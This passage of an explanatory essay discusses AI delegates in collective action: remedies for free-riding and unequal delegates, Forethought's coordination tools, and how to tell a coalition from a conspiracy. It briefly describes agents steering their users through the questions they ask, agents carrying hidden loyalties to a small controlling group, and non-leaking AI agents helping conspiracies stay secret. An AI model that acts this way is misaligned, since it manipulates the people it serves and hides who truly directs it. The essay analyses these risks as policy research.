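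Low and Duys found several weaknesses. An agent can steer its user by which questions it asks. A parent asked about children's mental health may lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but against it if asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online. Someone could also enter several agents to sway the result. Getting users to come back and correct their agents proved at least as hard as representing them in the first place. Uncorrected agents may end up reflecting the company that built the underlying model, which would give that company, a concentrated principal, influence over thousands of supposedly separate agents.

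Agreement also doesn't guarantee action. Peixoto points out that universal background checks for gun buyers have broad support in the United States, yet the policy has stalled.

### Remedies and the mechanisms they target

| Remedy | What it mainly targets | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A state that works to empower its citizens | Free-riding | Powerful groups may capture the state |
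| Better coordination tools for the public | Bargaining and monitoring costs | Members can still refuse to contribute |
| Guaranteed access to capable delegates | Unequal delegates | Equal delegates may still free-ride |
| Audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties | Small groups that secretly control many AI agents | Openly lawful concentration of wealth |

Kulveit favours the first remedy because he doubts that loyal delegates can protect individuals without institutions designed for that purpose. Unlike a voluntary buyers' association, a state can make everyone contribute. But the remedy depends on citizens keeping control of a government that may need them less and less. 80,000 Hours also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

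Guaranteed access is easier to provide. Krier's publicly funded agents would give everyone a basic delegate, and 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best AI capabilities widely whenever that is safe. Where sharing is unsafe, several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, could have access instead. Guaranteed access would help buyers who now bargain with weak agents or none, but each of 40,000 excellent delegates could still decide to withhold 5 dollars.

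In 2026, the research organisation Forethought published designs for coordination tools that help the public resist harmful groups more than they help such groups form. One is an AI facilitator that interviews up to 300 people privately, summarises where they agree and revises its proposals until most can accept them. Another is a matchmaking service that looks for people with compatible aims. A third is an AI auditor that examines an organisation's confidential records, answers agreed questions about them and then deletes its copy.

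### Telling a coalition from a conspiracy

Each of these tools could also help the four sellers. The auditor could check every seller's invoices for secret discounts without showing the invoices to the other sellers. Matchmaking could also help people plot a coup. An officer takes a serious risk by asking colleagues to join one, and a service that revealed two people to each other only if both were willing would remove much of that risk.

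AI could weaken another natural defence against conspiracies, the risk that someone will talk. If each member has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, a group of 100 has a 0.6 percent chance of keeping it secret. If AI agents that don't leak replace all but four members, the chance rises to 81 percent.

A simple ban on private coordination would hurt people with good reasons to hide. Peixoto describes how civil rights groups in the 1960s paid for long-distance telephone lines so that activists could report violence without going through hostile operators. The FBI tapped the lines. Tenants who fear eviction and employees who want to report a crime may need the same kind of privacy.

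One solution is to publish a group's terms but not its members' names. Peixoto mentions cryptographic methods that could show how much support a campaign has without exposing individuals. The buyers' association would lose little by announcing that 10,000 people will switch to any seller that gives them 2 dollars off, since it needs publicity to recruit. But the four sellers could hardly announce an agreement to keep the price 5 dollars too high.

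A service could also require a minimum number of verified people before an agreement took effect, and let anyone join who accepted the terms. A threshold of 1,000 would exclude a group of only four sellers, as long as the service counted people rather than agents. Developers could train delegates to obey the law and so refuse to help competitors fix prices.

Forethought's designs include AI oversight of public institutions. Software compares an agency's internal records with its public statements and reports any contradictions to the public, while keeping the records secret.

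Some small groups deserve help with confidential agreements. For example, a few states might accept limits on dangerous weapons only if they could verify each other's compliance without revealing military secrets. A minimum group size for using a confidential service would block that agreement as well as a cartel's, so an outside body would need to decide which small groups could use the service.

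These safeguards apply only to people who use the tools that contain them. A seller with $600,000 a year at stake could pay for a private tool without them, while most buyers would depend on public tools. Competition authorities would therefore still have to look for secret agreements among the sellers, even if developers designed the public tools carefully.
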